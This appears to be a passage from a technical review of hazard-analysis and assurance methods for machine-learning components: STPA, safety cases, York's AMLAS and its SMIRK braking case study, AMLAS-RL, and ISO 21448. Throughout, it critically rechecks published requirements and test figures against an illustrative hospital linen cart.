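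In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an airliner's wheel sensors briefly report a speed of zero while the anti-skid system is working. The automatic brake controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to write out full scenarios like this one, because a list such as "sensor failure, loss of power" would hide how several factors combine. They say such a list would in effect be an FMEA.

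To explain how the cart could fail to brake, a team might write that a worker used an override to move the cart off a ramp and forgot to cancel it, or that the brake command reached the brakes late because the cart's computer was busy. Both scenarios suggest a remedy. In a third scenario, the cameras worked and the picture was clear, but the model did not detect the person. In the handbook's scheme, the controller received correct feedback and interpreted it incorrectly. This scenario covers every picture that the model gets wrong, much like the catch-all cause in the York researchers' lane-keeping tables.

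In the fourth step of STPA, analysts have no rule for when to stop adding causes and no way to check that they have found them all. The handbook's lists of causes end with "Etc." or "other problems", and Thomas writes that this step had traditionally been a brainstorming exercise. The 2013 procedure generates basic scenarios from the tables, such as "door open command provided but door does not open", but people still have to supply the causes. Thomas (2012), in a report for Sandia National Laboratories, criticised fault trees for the same two problems.

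### Opening the black box

Kou and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to how analysts draw the diagram. They say ordinary STPA treats a whole driving model as a single black box and begins only once the car is on the road. Their extension, UniSTPA, covers the modules inside the model and the stages of its development. They tried it on an end-to-end highway driving system, meaning that developers train its parts together, from sensor data to driving commands. The system drives the car but must be able to hand control back to the driver.

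They list four losses: injury, damage to the car, traffic violations and disruption, and loss of the user's trust. Their six hazards are that the car

- fails to keep its position in the lane,
- does not keep a safe distance from others,
- follows an unreasonable path,
- operates outside its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant for,
- responds wrongly to traffic signals, or
- fails to hand over control safely when the system degrades.

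For lack of space, Kou and colleagues print only 14 "representative" unsafe control actions from a longer list, and causes for six of the 14. Some entries concern people's decisions, such as developers leaving weaving traffic at highway ramps out of the simulated scenes or setting the safety thresholds too leniently. Others concern the car's behavior on the road, such as failing to prompt the driver when it leaves its operational design domain. A third group concerns the model, including "insufficient detection of small obstacles" on the road surface and inaccurate predictions of when other drivers will change lanes.

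Including the developers makes sense, because choosing training scenes and setting thresholds are control actions, like braking, and a manager can correct a bad choice. Leveson and Thomas had already drawn control structures that include managers, regulators and a product's development as well as its operation. The complaint that STPA starts with the vehicle on the road therefore applies more to how people have used the method than to the method itself.

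The analysis works less well inside the model itself. "Insufficient detection of small obstacles" contains no command and barely any context, so it does not fit Thomas's four parts. It describes a component that produces wrong outputs, and the table lists each entry's type under "Failure Mode". The listed causes are too few small obstacles in the training data, poor labelling of them, and a network design that detects them poorly. These closely resemble the "insufficient training data" in the FMEA table for traffic signs. Inside the model, the analysts were again listing ways a component can fail, and there is no more reason to think their list is complete than there is for an FMEA table.

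Drawing the modules separately did help Kou and colleagues find problems where one module passes information to another. One cause they give for poor lane-change predictions is that data arrives late from another module, so the prediction is already out of date. An analyst who drew the model as one box could easily miss this. But the method helps only when the modules have explicit interfaces, and the study is restricted to models of that kind. The warehouse cart's model has no such modules, and neither do the models in some of the robots that turn spoken instructions directly into movements.

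Kou and colleagues also say that an ordinary STPA focused on operation would have missed most of their 14 unsafe actions. Eleven of the 14 belong to stages before the car is on the road, so this follows from their choice to include those stages in the analysis. They do not report running an ordinary STPA on the same system for comparison.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three systems: a linear model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a learned controller for insulin injections, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The insulin controller is the closest to the cart, because it acts on a physical process without a person approving each dose. They concluded that STPA's main concepts and steps apply to AI systems but need adapting to models that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex outputs, and that the adaptations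 needed vary with the kind of model. Their work is good evidence that people can carry out the method on learned systems, but it did not test how many hazards they missed.

### Evidence and cost

Leveson and Thomas write that in all of the many comparisons so far, analysts using STPA found every cause found with the older methods (fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP), and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They say that in some comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts weren't told about, and only those using STPA found its cause. Leveson and Thomas also say that STPA took much less time and money. Their handbook gives no figures for these claims and refers readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on the method.

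Other results are more mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems. STPA led to more software safety requirements, but took inexperienced analysts longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results. Kou and colleagues, who favour STPA, rate its cost as high and FMEA's as low.

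Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing software. Had they done the analysis at the start, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for less than one person-year of work, but the estimate was made with hindsight, and Thomas co-wrote the account that Mylius quotes. Mylius mentions no comparison with another method, so an FMEA, or simply two engineers thinking hard about the same software for five months, might also have found some of the defects.

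Google uses STPA on pure software systems, and the incidents that *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) gives as examples are slow responses, errors and complete outages. Google now trains its staff in the method and reports increasing success at finding problems before they cause an outage. For a warehouse owner, this is good evidence that STPA finds bad interactions between programs, but weaker evidence that it helps with a camera model that misses people.

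Much of the effort goes into finding out how a system works. For the insulin controller, a member of Rismani and colleagues' team met two researchers every month for eight months. Mylius responds to the objection about effort by noting that a team can start with the worst losses and reuse much of the analysis for later products, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The analysis would still depend on the analyst, since two competent teams could both follow the handbook correctly and choose different context variables for the same cart.

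STPA also deliberately produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know how likely a hazard is before a detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. They cite a typical aviation requirement that an aircraft should lose all wheel braking on landing or a rejected take-off fewer than five times in ten million flights. In their view, engineers could work to such numbers when brakes were nearly all hardware, but cannot show that a system full of software meets them. They have also seen project teams dismiss reasonable scenarios as extremely unlikely. Analysts using STPA therefore assume the worst and keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard already exists.

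This is a sensible way to decide what to design against, but it doesn't help the warehouse owner much to judge whether the finished cart is safe enough. The row "does not brake with a person ahead" is the same for a model that misses one person in a thousand as for one that misses one in ten million. The matching constraint is that the model must always brake for a person, which a camera model probably won't do. Somebody has to decide what miss rate is tolerable and then measure the model's actual rate.

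Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best method available where data is scarce and the possible harm is severe. That is reasonable for the most advanced AI models, which are Mylius's subject. But a warehouse operator can record thousands of encounters between carts and people in a few months, so it makes sense to count them.

### Arguing that a system is safe

An analyst using STPA looks for ways a system could do harm, while someone writing a safety case argues that the system is acceptably safe. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, objects that writing a safety case invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that something is true tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it. In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas make a related complaint about safety work that starts late. They describe teams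 that discover design flaws when it is too late to fix them, and then put their effort into arguing that the flaws don't need fixing. When those arguments fail, the teams fall back on expensive and ineffective remedies, such as expecting operators to notice problems and deal with them.

The best-known example of a bad safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had been completed the year before, and the people who wrote it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

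This is the bias that Leveson describes, but it does not mean that safety cases are a mistake. The Haddon-Cave review proposed renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, not abolishing them. A team that was sure its aircraft was safe could also have filled in STPA tables carelessly, leaving out the awkward context variables.

Mylius draws on the review to argue that STPA should stay focused on action, and proposes building the safety case out of the results. At the top is the claim that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context. Below it are claims that each loss will not happen, supported by claims that each hazard will not arise. The argument then goes down through the control actions, the ways in which each could be unsafe and the scenarios behind them, until it reaches evidence that a particular safeguard is in place. One branch of the cart's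 case would run:

- The cart is acceptably safe in this warehouse.
- It does not injure anyone.
- It is never moving with a person within its stopping distance.
- The model does not fail to brake when a person is that close.
- The model does not miss people who are lying on the floor.
- Evidence: results from test pictures of people on the floor.

This order of work helps counter confirmation bias, because the team writes down how the cart could hurt someone before arguing that it won't. Each claim also traces back to a specific part of the analysis, so if the warehouse polishes its floor, engineers can find the claims about stopping distance and check whether they still hold. Mylius adds that a team with an existing safety case can use STPA to look for gaps in it.

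Mylius argues that this pattern builds confidence that the safety case has not missed a cause. That confidence can be no greater than the confidence in the fourth step, which has no natural end for the cart's camera pictures. The wording of the branch is also too strong for a learned component. The claims say "never" and "does not", and each follows from the ones below it, but the evidence at the bottom will be something like 4,990 correct answers out of 5,000. Every claim above that evidence must then say how often something happens, and the figure holds only for the mix of scenes in the test, as it did for the linen cart.

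Another way to resist the bias is to record objections in the safety case and require an answer to each. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. A reviewer of the cart's case might object that all the people in the test pictures were actors lying on a clean, well-lit floor. The firm could answer by collecting pictures from real aisles, or by keeping the cart out of the darker ones. If it had no answer, the objection would stay in the document, where the warehouse owner could see it. Reviewers can draw objections from the loss scenarios in an STPA, since each one describes how somebody could get hurt. The reviewer should preferably not work for the firm that sells the cart, because an author who supplies both the objections and the answers can choose easy objections.

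## Turning system hazards into requirements on the model

The claim "the cart is never moving with a person within its stopping distance" is about a machine in a building, but developers train and test the cart's camera model on pictures. They therefore need requirements they can check on pictures: what share of people the model must find, at what distance, and how many false alarms it may raise. Someone has to derive these requirements from the claim and justify the numbers. Researchers at the University of York have published a procedure for this, and a Swedish team has applied all of it to a simulated car and published the results in enough detail for others to check.

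### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage passes documents, data or a model to the next and adds a piece to the safety case. The guidance is mainly for models, such as the linen cart's camera model, that developers train in advance on labelled examples.

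| Stage | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements on the whole system, and descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The safety requirements that the component has to meet |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model, and the results of checking them |
| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Requirements on the data, and three separate data sets |
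| 4. Learning | Two of the data sets | A trained model, with a log of the developers' decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model and the third data set | Independent test results |
| 6. Deployment | The model and a set of realistic scenarios | Tests of the whole system, and a log of the errors to expect |

The work is iterative. If verification shows that the model fails in low sun, for example, the developers may have to collect more data or reconsider the requirement.

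At the first stage, the requirement contains no machine-learning terms. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The second stage makes the requirement specific to a model that draws bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark detected objects. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Later in the example, the requirements are a position error of at most 5 pixels and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in finding anyone present. The model must also meet robustness requirements, such as finding people whatever their pose.

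Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what the written requirements cover. Machine-learning developers often leave requirements implicit in their data, which Hawkins and colleagues warn is a serious problem for rare events such as accidents. They name two common ways to check that the measurable requirements still serve the original purpose: experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them and watch what happens.

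Data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Completeness cannot usually be achieved. For a model that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, the data would need to cover 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning, and the developers would then have to explain why that gap does not matter.

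The developers train the model on one data set and choose between candidate models with another. A separate team collects a third set, the verification data, to try to make the model fail. The team keeps this set hidden from the developers because, if they saw a picture that the model got wrong, they could train the model to get that picture right without improving it on similar ones.

### Where the first requirement comes from

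AMLAS takes the system requirements as given. Its argument explicitly assumes that they are correct, and the evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole system. The acceptable level of risk also has to come from outside AMLAS.

York's companion guidance, SACE, covers this earlier work. The university first published it in 2022, and the current version is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which draws on SACE for trains still at the concept stage, describes SACE as an iterative, eight-stage method that derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. For the linen cart, that analysis would have to cover the corridors, the patients and the fire doors, and it would produce the requirement about stopping distance.

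Engineers must then decide how much of the requirement falls on the camera model. If the cart also has a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact, the model can perform somewhat worse without making the cart more dangerous, as Hawkins and colleagues note for backups in general. The right limit for the model depends on the bumper and on how hard the cart hits before the switch works, so two hospitals could buy the same camera model and need different limits.

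### SMIRK's hazards and limits

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) took a system through all six stages in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* and published the code, data and safety case. SMIRK is an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians. It exists only in a driving simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real car. It is useful as a demonstration of the method, but its scores don't show what current detectors can do because its own detector is a small off-the-shelf network.

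SMIRK's operational design domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues did not design SMIRK for people sitting or lying on the road. Even for such easy driving conditions, the safety case needed all 34 of the documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

SMIRK works in several steps:

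1. The radar picks up an object, and the software calculates the time to a collision.
2. If that is less than four seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a filter compares that part of the image with the training pictures and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar.
4. A set of simple rules rejects physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian.
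5. If nothing has rejected the object, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The filter is a second network, trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar things less accurately than familiar ones, so SMIRK treats a large error as a sign that an object is unfamiliar. If the filter rejects an object once, SMIRK ignores that object from then on and leaves the driver to deal with it.

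Borg and colleagues started from the system requirement that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis workshop identified two ways SMIRK could violate this requirement. It might miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it might brake when no collision is imminent, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

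They then set numerical limits on the component that recognises pedestrians. It must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss at most 7% within 50 metres. It may raise false alarms within 80 metres in at most 0.1% of images. In 99% of five-image sequences, it must miss a pedestrian no more than once. It must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process ten images a second.

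The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, where it appears without a derivation. Borg and colleagues say they validated it for SMIRK in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. An earlier study by Henriksson and others inspired the 7% and 0.1% limits. Borg's team adapted the general set of requirements from a 2020 study of pedestrian detection at crossings, which several of the York researchers co-wrote.

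The four-second threshold also came from an earlier system, but Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances at different speeds. It fits the 80-metre range as well, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. They report no comparable calculation for the percentages.

### What the verification data showed

Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The images showed three human figures (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker) as well as cubes and pyramids. None of these had appeared in the developers' data.

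| Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% found within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false alarms per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone raised 330 false alarms within 80 metres, about twice the limit. The filter cut them to 23, but it also rejected real pedestrians, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 of the extra misses were within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to brake. (One of the published tables gives the total within 50 metres as 2,972 and two others give 2,927. Only the second figure fits the rest.)

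The last row of the table shows that SMIRK with the filter failed one of its written requirements, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it met them all. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, and SMIRK had them in 2.3%. The paper's results tables use a limit of 3% instead, without explaining the change.

The totals also hide how unevenly the filter worked. Over the whole data set, including distant figures, these are the numbers of images in which SMIRK missed each one:

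| Figure | Detector alone | With the filter | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

Borg and colleagues label the first two rows "males" and "females", but each group contains a single simulated figure. The difference shows that the filter treated this road worker as unfamiliar, but it is not evidence that the filter treats men worse than women. If the three figures appear in about equal numbers of close images, roughly 31,000 each, SMIRK missed the worker in more than 8% of the worker's images, which is above the 7% limit that the pooled result easily meets. The team checked the child separately, because the detector had the most trouble with children, and found a miss rate of 0.81% within 50 metres. They do not report the same check for the worker, although they also require SMIRK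 to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

On the developers' own test images, the filter had added only 20 misses. Those images showed a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual, and both styles appeared in the training data. Separate verification data revealed a problem that the developers could not have seen in their own data. But the problem did not count as a failure, because the requirement set a limit only for all pedestrians together.

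### Errors in images and dangers on the road

A false alarm in these tables is not the same thing as ghost braking. To score an image, testers compare the detector's box with the correct one by dividing the area that the boxes share by the total area that they cover:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

SMIRK's testers counted a pedestrian as found if the detector's box and the pedestrian's true box had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. If the detector found a pedestrian but drew the box badly, they counted a false alarm. Roughly half of the detector's 330 false alarms were pyramids, which could have made the car brake unnecessarily, and the rest were children. After filtering, 23 false alarms remained. None were pyramids, and most were distant children with badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been correct.

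The 94.4% figure for pedestrians found also needs care, because Borg and colleagues divide by all the images within 80 metres, including those that show only a cube or a pyramid. Among the images in which a pedestrian counted as either found or missed, SMIRK with the filter found about 98%.

Missing a pedestrian in one image may not matter either, because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later, when a car at 70 km/h has travelled about two metres. A long run of misses is much more dangerous, and the filter makes long runs likely because SMIRK keeps ignoring any object the filter has rejected once.

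The sixth stage of AMLAS tests the whole system to account for the difference between errors in images and dangers on the road. The team defined ranges for the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and for the speed of the car. They selected 25 scenarios from the 2,430 possible combinations. They say that these cover every pair of values, but 25 scenarios cannot do so, because six appearances and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. For example, only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, which leaves five of the appearances untested in that direction.

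SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios, each time on the first image after the radar's warning, but two scenarios still ended in collisions. In one, a woman starts 20 metres away and runs straight towards the car, which is travelling at 16 metres per second and hits her at almost full speed. In the other, the pedestrian starts 15 metres away and the car slows from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. The detector made no error in either case. The pedestrians were too close for braking to prevent a collision, and both tests counted as passes because the requirement was only that SMIRK should start to brake.

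SMIRK also braked for the road worker in all four of his scenarios. Four runs are too few to contradict the image tests, because a system that missed him 8% of the time would still have about a 72% chance of braking in all four. In 13 further scenarios with cubes, cones and other shapes, SMIRK never braked. It also passed repeats of the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. All these tests ran in the simulator, where all pedestrians shared one radar signature and all shapes shared another, much simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

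### Models that learn by trial and error

SMIRK's detector only outputs detections, whereas the model on the warehouse cart issues the driving commands itself. Developers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, a formula called the reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, as AMLAS-RL. The largest change is in the third stage. Such a controller's actions determine what it encounters next, so developers can't collect all its data beforehand. The stage therefore produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of three data sets. The four headings for data apply to the simulator and the way developers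 use it. Accuracy, for instance, means that the simulator must reproduce how the real vehicle moves.

The second stage involves less work if a model controls the entire vehicle, because requirements on the model and on the vehicle are then nearly the same and little needs translating. The developers also have to record the reward function, because a model can earn a high score by doing something nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its load.

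Their demonstration is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle with a limited energy supply, one obstacle and eight zones that could damage the goods. They set three requirements. The vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, and it must spend no more than 20 time steps in the unsafe zones. The third requirement is awkwardly worded, but in their checks it means the vehicle may hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The 20-step limit came from a hazard and operability study, and the 60% threshold from unspecified "domain knowledge".

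| Test | Reached the destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but did not meet the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the third stage to revise the plans, so their vehicle never reached deployment. The result is useful for the method because the verification team deliberately chose a difficult situation, as AMLAS recommends, and found a weakness that the random tests did not reveal.

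The passes are less convincing. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the test results are averages. If three missions in four avoided the unsafe zones and the fourth spent 62 steps in them, the average would be 15.5, even though a quarter of the missions broke the limit. Neither the pass at 60.2% nor the failure at 57.6% is firmly established either, because both success rates are close to 60% and chance alone can shift the result by about three percentage points either way with 1,000 trials, and by about six with 250.

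Imrie and colleagues also wrote the requirements as formulas for a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The published formulas swap the codes for hitting the obstacle and reaching the destination, so they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach its destination in at most 10%. The reported results show that the error is only in the paper, since the model checker calculated a 60.4% probability of reaching the destination. But the same error in working software would leave a team checking for the opposite of what it wanted, so someone other than the person who wrote each formula should check it against the original sentence.

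Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the demonstration with a physical robot. They also describe a 2024 safety case by Sivakumar and others for a reinforcement-learning component on the Quanser QCar, a physical test vehicle. Sivakumar's team built on AMLAS and SMIRK, but they applied only three of the six stages and did so after the component was finished.

### Why should 93% be enough?

In both demonstrations, readers can trace each limit to the tests that checked it. The link from each limit to the safety of the machine is much weaker. Borg and colleagues had representatives of the partner organisations inspect the requirements, and added two on pedestrians' size and appearance as a result. But they gave no calculation to show why the limit was 93% and not 90% or 99.9%.

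The system tests can't justify it either. SMIRK's detector spotted the pedestrian immediately in all 25 scenarios, so the tests provide no evidence about how the car would behave with a detector that finds only 93% of pedestrians, which the requirements would also have accepted.

The simulation check that Hawkins and colleagues suggest could provide such evidence. Engineers would replace the real detector with an artificial one set to miss 7% of the images, then count the collisions. They would need to try more than one pattern of misses, because the danger from a detector that scores 93% depends on which images it misses. The car would usually brake a tenth of a second late at worst if the misses were scattered at random, but it would not brake at all for seven pedestrians in a hundred if the misses all concerned the same people.

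SMIRK's limit on five-image sequences would rule out the second detector. Oddly, it would rule out the first as well. With independent misses at 7%, the chance of two or more in five images is:

1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.042

That is 4.2% of sequences, and the limit is 1%. If misses were independent, a detector would have to find about 97% of pedestrians to meet that limit. The two limits therefore don't seem to come from a single calculation of what the brakes need. The unexplained change from 1% to 3% is more worrying because the sequence limit is closer to what matters on the road.

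If the false-alarm limit had been 0.25%, the detector would have met every limit in the table without the filter. The filter removed about 165 false alarms caused by pyramids but added 2,762 misses of real people. It might still be worth having, since the driver can do nothing about ghost braking, but judging that requires estimating how often each hazard would arise on the road and how many people it would injure. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of the two hazards but did not put them on a common scale.

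A derived limit would start from the harm that people are prepared to accept. For the linen cart, a simple version is:

contacts per year = people in the cart's path × chance that the model misses them until too late × chance that they do not step aside

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital accepts one contact in ten years, or 0.1 a year. Each year, 10,000 people are in the cart's path, and 99 in every 100 would step aside if it failed to stop. The highest acceptable miss rate is then 0.1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.01), or one person in a thousand. This rate is per person, so engineers would still have to work out how misses in single images combine as the cart approaches.

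The answer changes on the ward where two in every hundred people are lying on the floor, because these people, 200 of the 10,000, can't step aside. Even if the cart never touched anyone else, the limit for them would be 0.1 ÷ 200, or one in 2,000. If the model kept missing half of them as the cart approached, there would be 100 contacts a year.

The arithmetic is easy, but its inputs are facts about the hospital, not the model. The hospital would have to count how many people the cart meets, how many of them are on the floor and how often the others move out of its way. It would also have to set a separate limit for each group the model might treat differently, which requires someone to identify those groups first.

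## Dangerous conditions that were not foreseen

If nobody at the hospital thinks of people lying on the floor, the linen cart can run into a fallen patient even when every part of it works as its makers intended. Carmakers have a standard for this kind of harm, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). The 2022 edition is still current, although ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

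### Harm without a malfunction

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hardware that breaks and software that contains faults. It assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is wrong. In one of its examples, an automatic braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard, although nothing has broken.

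ISO calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In the example, the insufficiency is inaccurate recognition, and the trigger is whatever made the sign look like a car. An insufficiency can also lie in the specification, for instance if it omits an uncommon road sign. The linen cart's insufficiency is that its model is bad at detecting people on the floor, and the trigger is a patient's fall. The standard identifies machine learning as an area where such weaknesses matter, and it excludes cyberattacks.

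The standard sorts scenarios, meaning short sequences of events around the vehicle, by whether the team knows about them and whether the system would behave dangerously in them. For the cart, the four areas might contain:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a visitor walks towards the cart | Area 2: a patient lies in its path |
| Unknown | Area 4: a clown visits the children's ward, and the model detects the clown | Area 3: a nurse carries a bunch of balloons, and the model misses the nurse |

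The team could fill in the bottom row only afterwards. The standard is meant to shrink areas 2 and 3, which need different evidence. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), it requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

### Searching circumstances instead of parts

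Borg and colleagues, who built the simulated braking system SMIRK, summarise the SOTIF process as a loop:

1. The team specifies the function and analyses its risks. It records any reasonable risk as accepted.
2. For the other risks, it looks for triggering conditions and judges how the system would respond to each.
3. In verification, it tests the system in the known hazardous scenarios.
4. In validation, it looks for unknown hazardous scenarios. Any that it finds become known ones.
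5. It estimates how likely the system is to meet the hazardous scenarios that remain unknown, and stops if that risk is small enough.

Whenever a result is unacceptable, the team changes the function and updates the requirements. The team could retrain the cart's model, ban the cart from some corridors, or have it call a porter when the model's confidence is low. The 2022 edition also added a clause on monitoring for problems after the product is in use.

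This search starts from a known wrong output, a missed person, and looks for the circumstances that produce it, whereas an FMEA starts from the parts. Finding causes was the weak point of the York researchers' lane-keeping tables. SOTIF makes this the main task, which suits a learned component much better, but there is no obvious limit to the number of possible circumstances.

Software can reduce the work of searching for unforeseen dangerous conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a statistical model of how known conditions affect a detector, and a test that picks out scenes the model does not explain. Experts had to examine only about 3% of the test scenes. Adding partly hidden objects to the model as a new triggering condition roughly halved the number of unexplained scenes. Adding dense traffic cut the number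 of unexplained scenes with missed objects by about a quarter.

Another approach is to generate scenarios in a simulator. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), software flags a layout as area 3 if the layout makes a robot's navigation system break a safety limit. Engineers then treat the layout as a known hazard, area 2, and try to move it to area 1 by changing the design. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman argued that simulation tests only what people have thought of. This is only partly right, because a simulator can produce an arrangement of a bed, a trolley and a visitor that nobody thought of. But it will never reveal the problem with the nurse if it doesn't include balloons.

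Estimating the risk of a scenario also requires care, because triggering conditions are seldom independent of the scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 50 of the cart's encounters happens at night and one in 50 involves a person on the floor. If half of the encounters with a person on the floor happen at night, one in 100 encounters involves both, whereas multiplying the two rates as if they were independent would give one in 2,500.

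### Limiting where the system works

The most direct way to shorten the search is to limit the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's designers did not have to study rain, headlights or crowds, because they limited the system to an empty country road in clear daylight. If the hospital bans the cart from the ward where people are often on the floor, the ban removes most encounters with that triggering condition without changing the model, but someone then has to carry that ward's linen.

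Such limits never remove every surprise. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) warns that even in simple environments, automated cars must cope with conditions that nobody tested them against. Similarly, even if the hospital bans the cart from a ward, people can still fall in the corridors where it runs.

When a car leaves its ODD, ISO expects either the driver to take over or the system to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the standard's counterpart to a safe state. Both responses depend on the driver or the system noticing that the car has left its ODD. Speed and position on a reliable map are easy to check, but "nothing unusual on the road" is much harder. One of the basic sources of uncertainty listed in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) is whether a car can detect that it has left its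 ODD when the cause is something nobody foresaw.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary case. A car has a hands-off driving feature meant only for motorways. While the car is on a similar-looking road close to a motorway, its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car steers out of its lane into another vehicle.

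Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm rated this hazard by the ISO 26262 procedure. They gave it a severity of S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), an exposure of E2 (low probability of the situation) and a controllability of C2 (normally controllable). Together these give the rating QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality control is enough. They say some people take this rating to mean that a component needs no further safety analysis.

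The February 2026 paper argues that this is a mistake for AI components. ISO 21448 calls for a closer look at the remaining risk whenever a hazard could injure someone and is not generally controllable, however rare the situation is. The same hazard is therefore excluded from one analysis but kept in the other. The QM rating also depends heavily on a judgement about exposure. At exposure level E3, the hazard would get A, the lowest of the four safety ratings, and at E4 it would get B. The stated reason for QM is that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe, but this is a weak defence when the car itself offered the feature.

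The logic is sound, but the example is constructed. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, for the sake of discussion, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level. They show that a QM rating can hide a hazard, but not how often it does.

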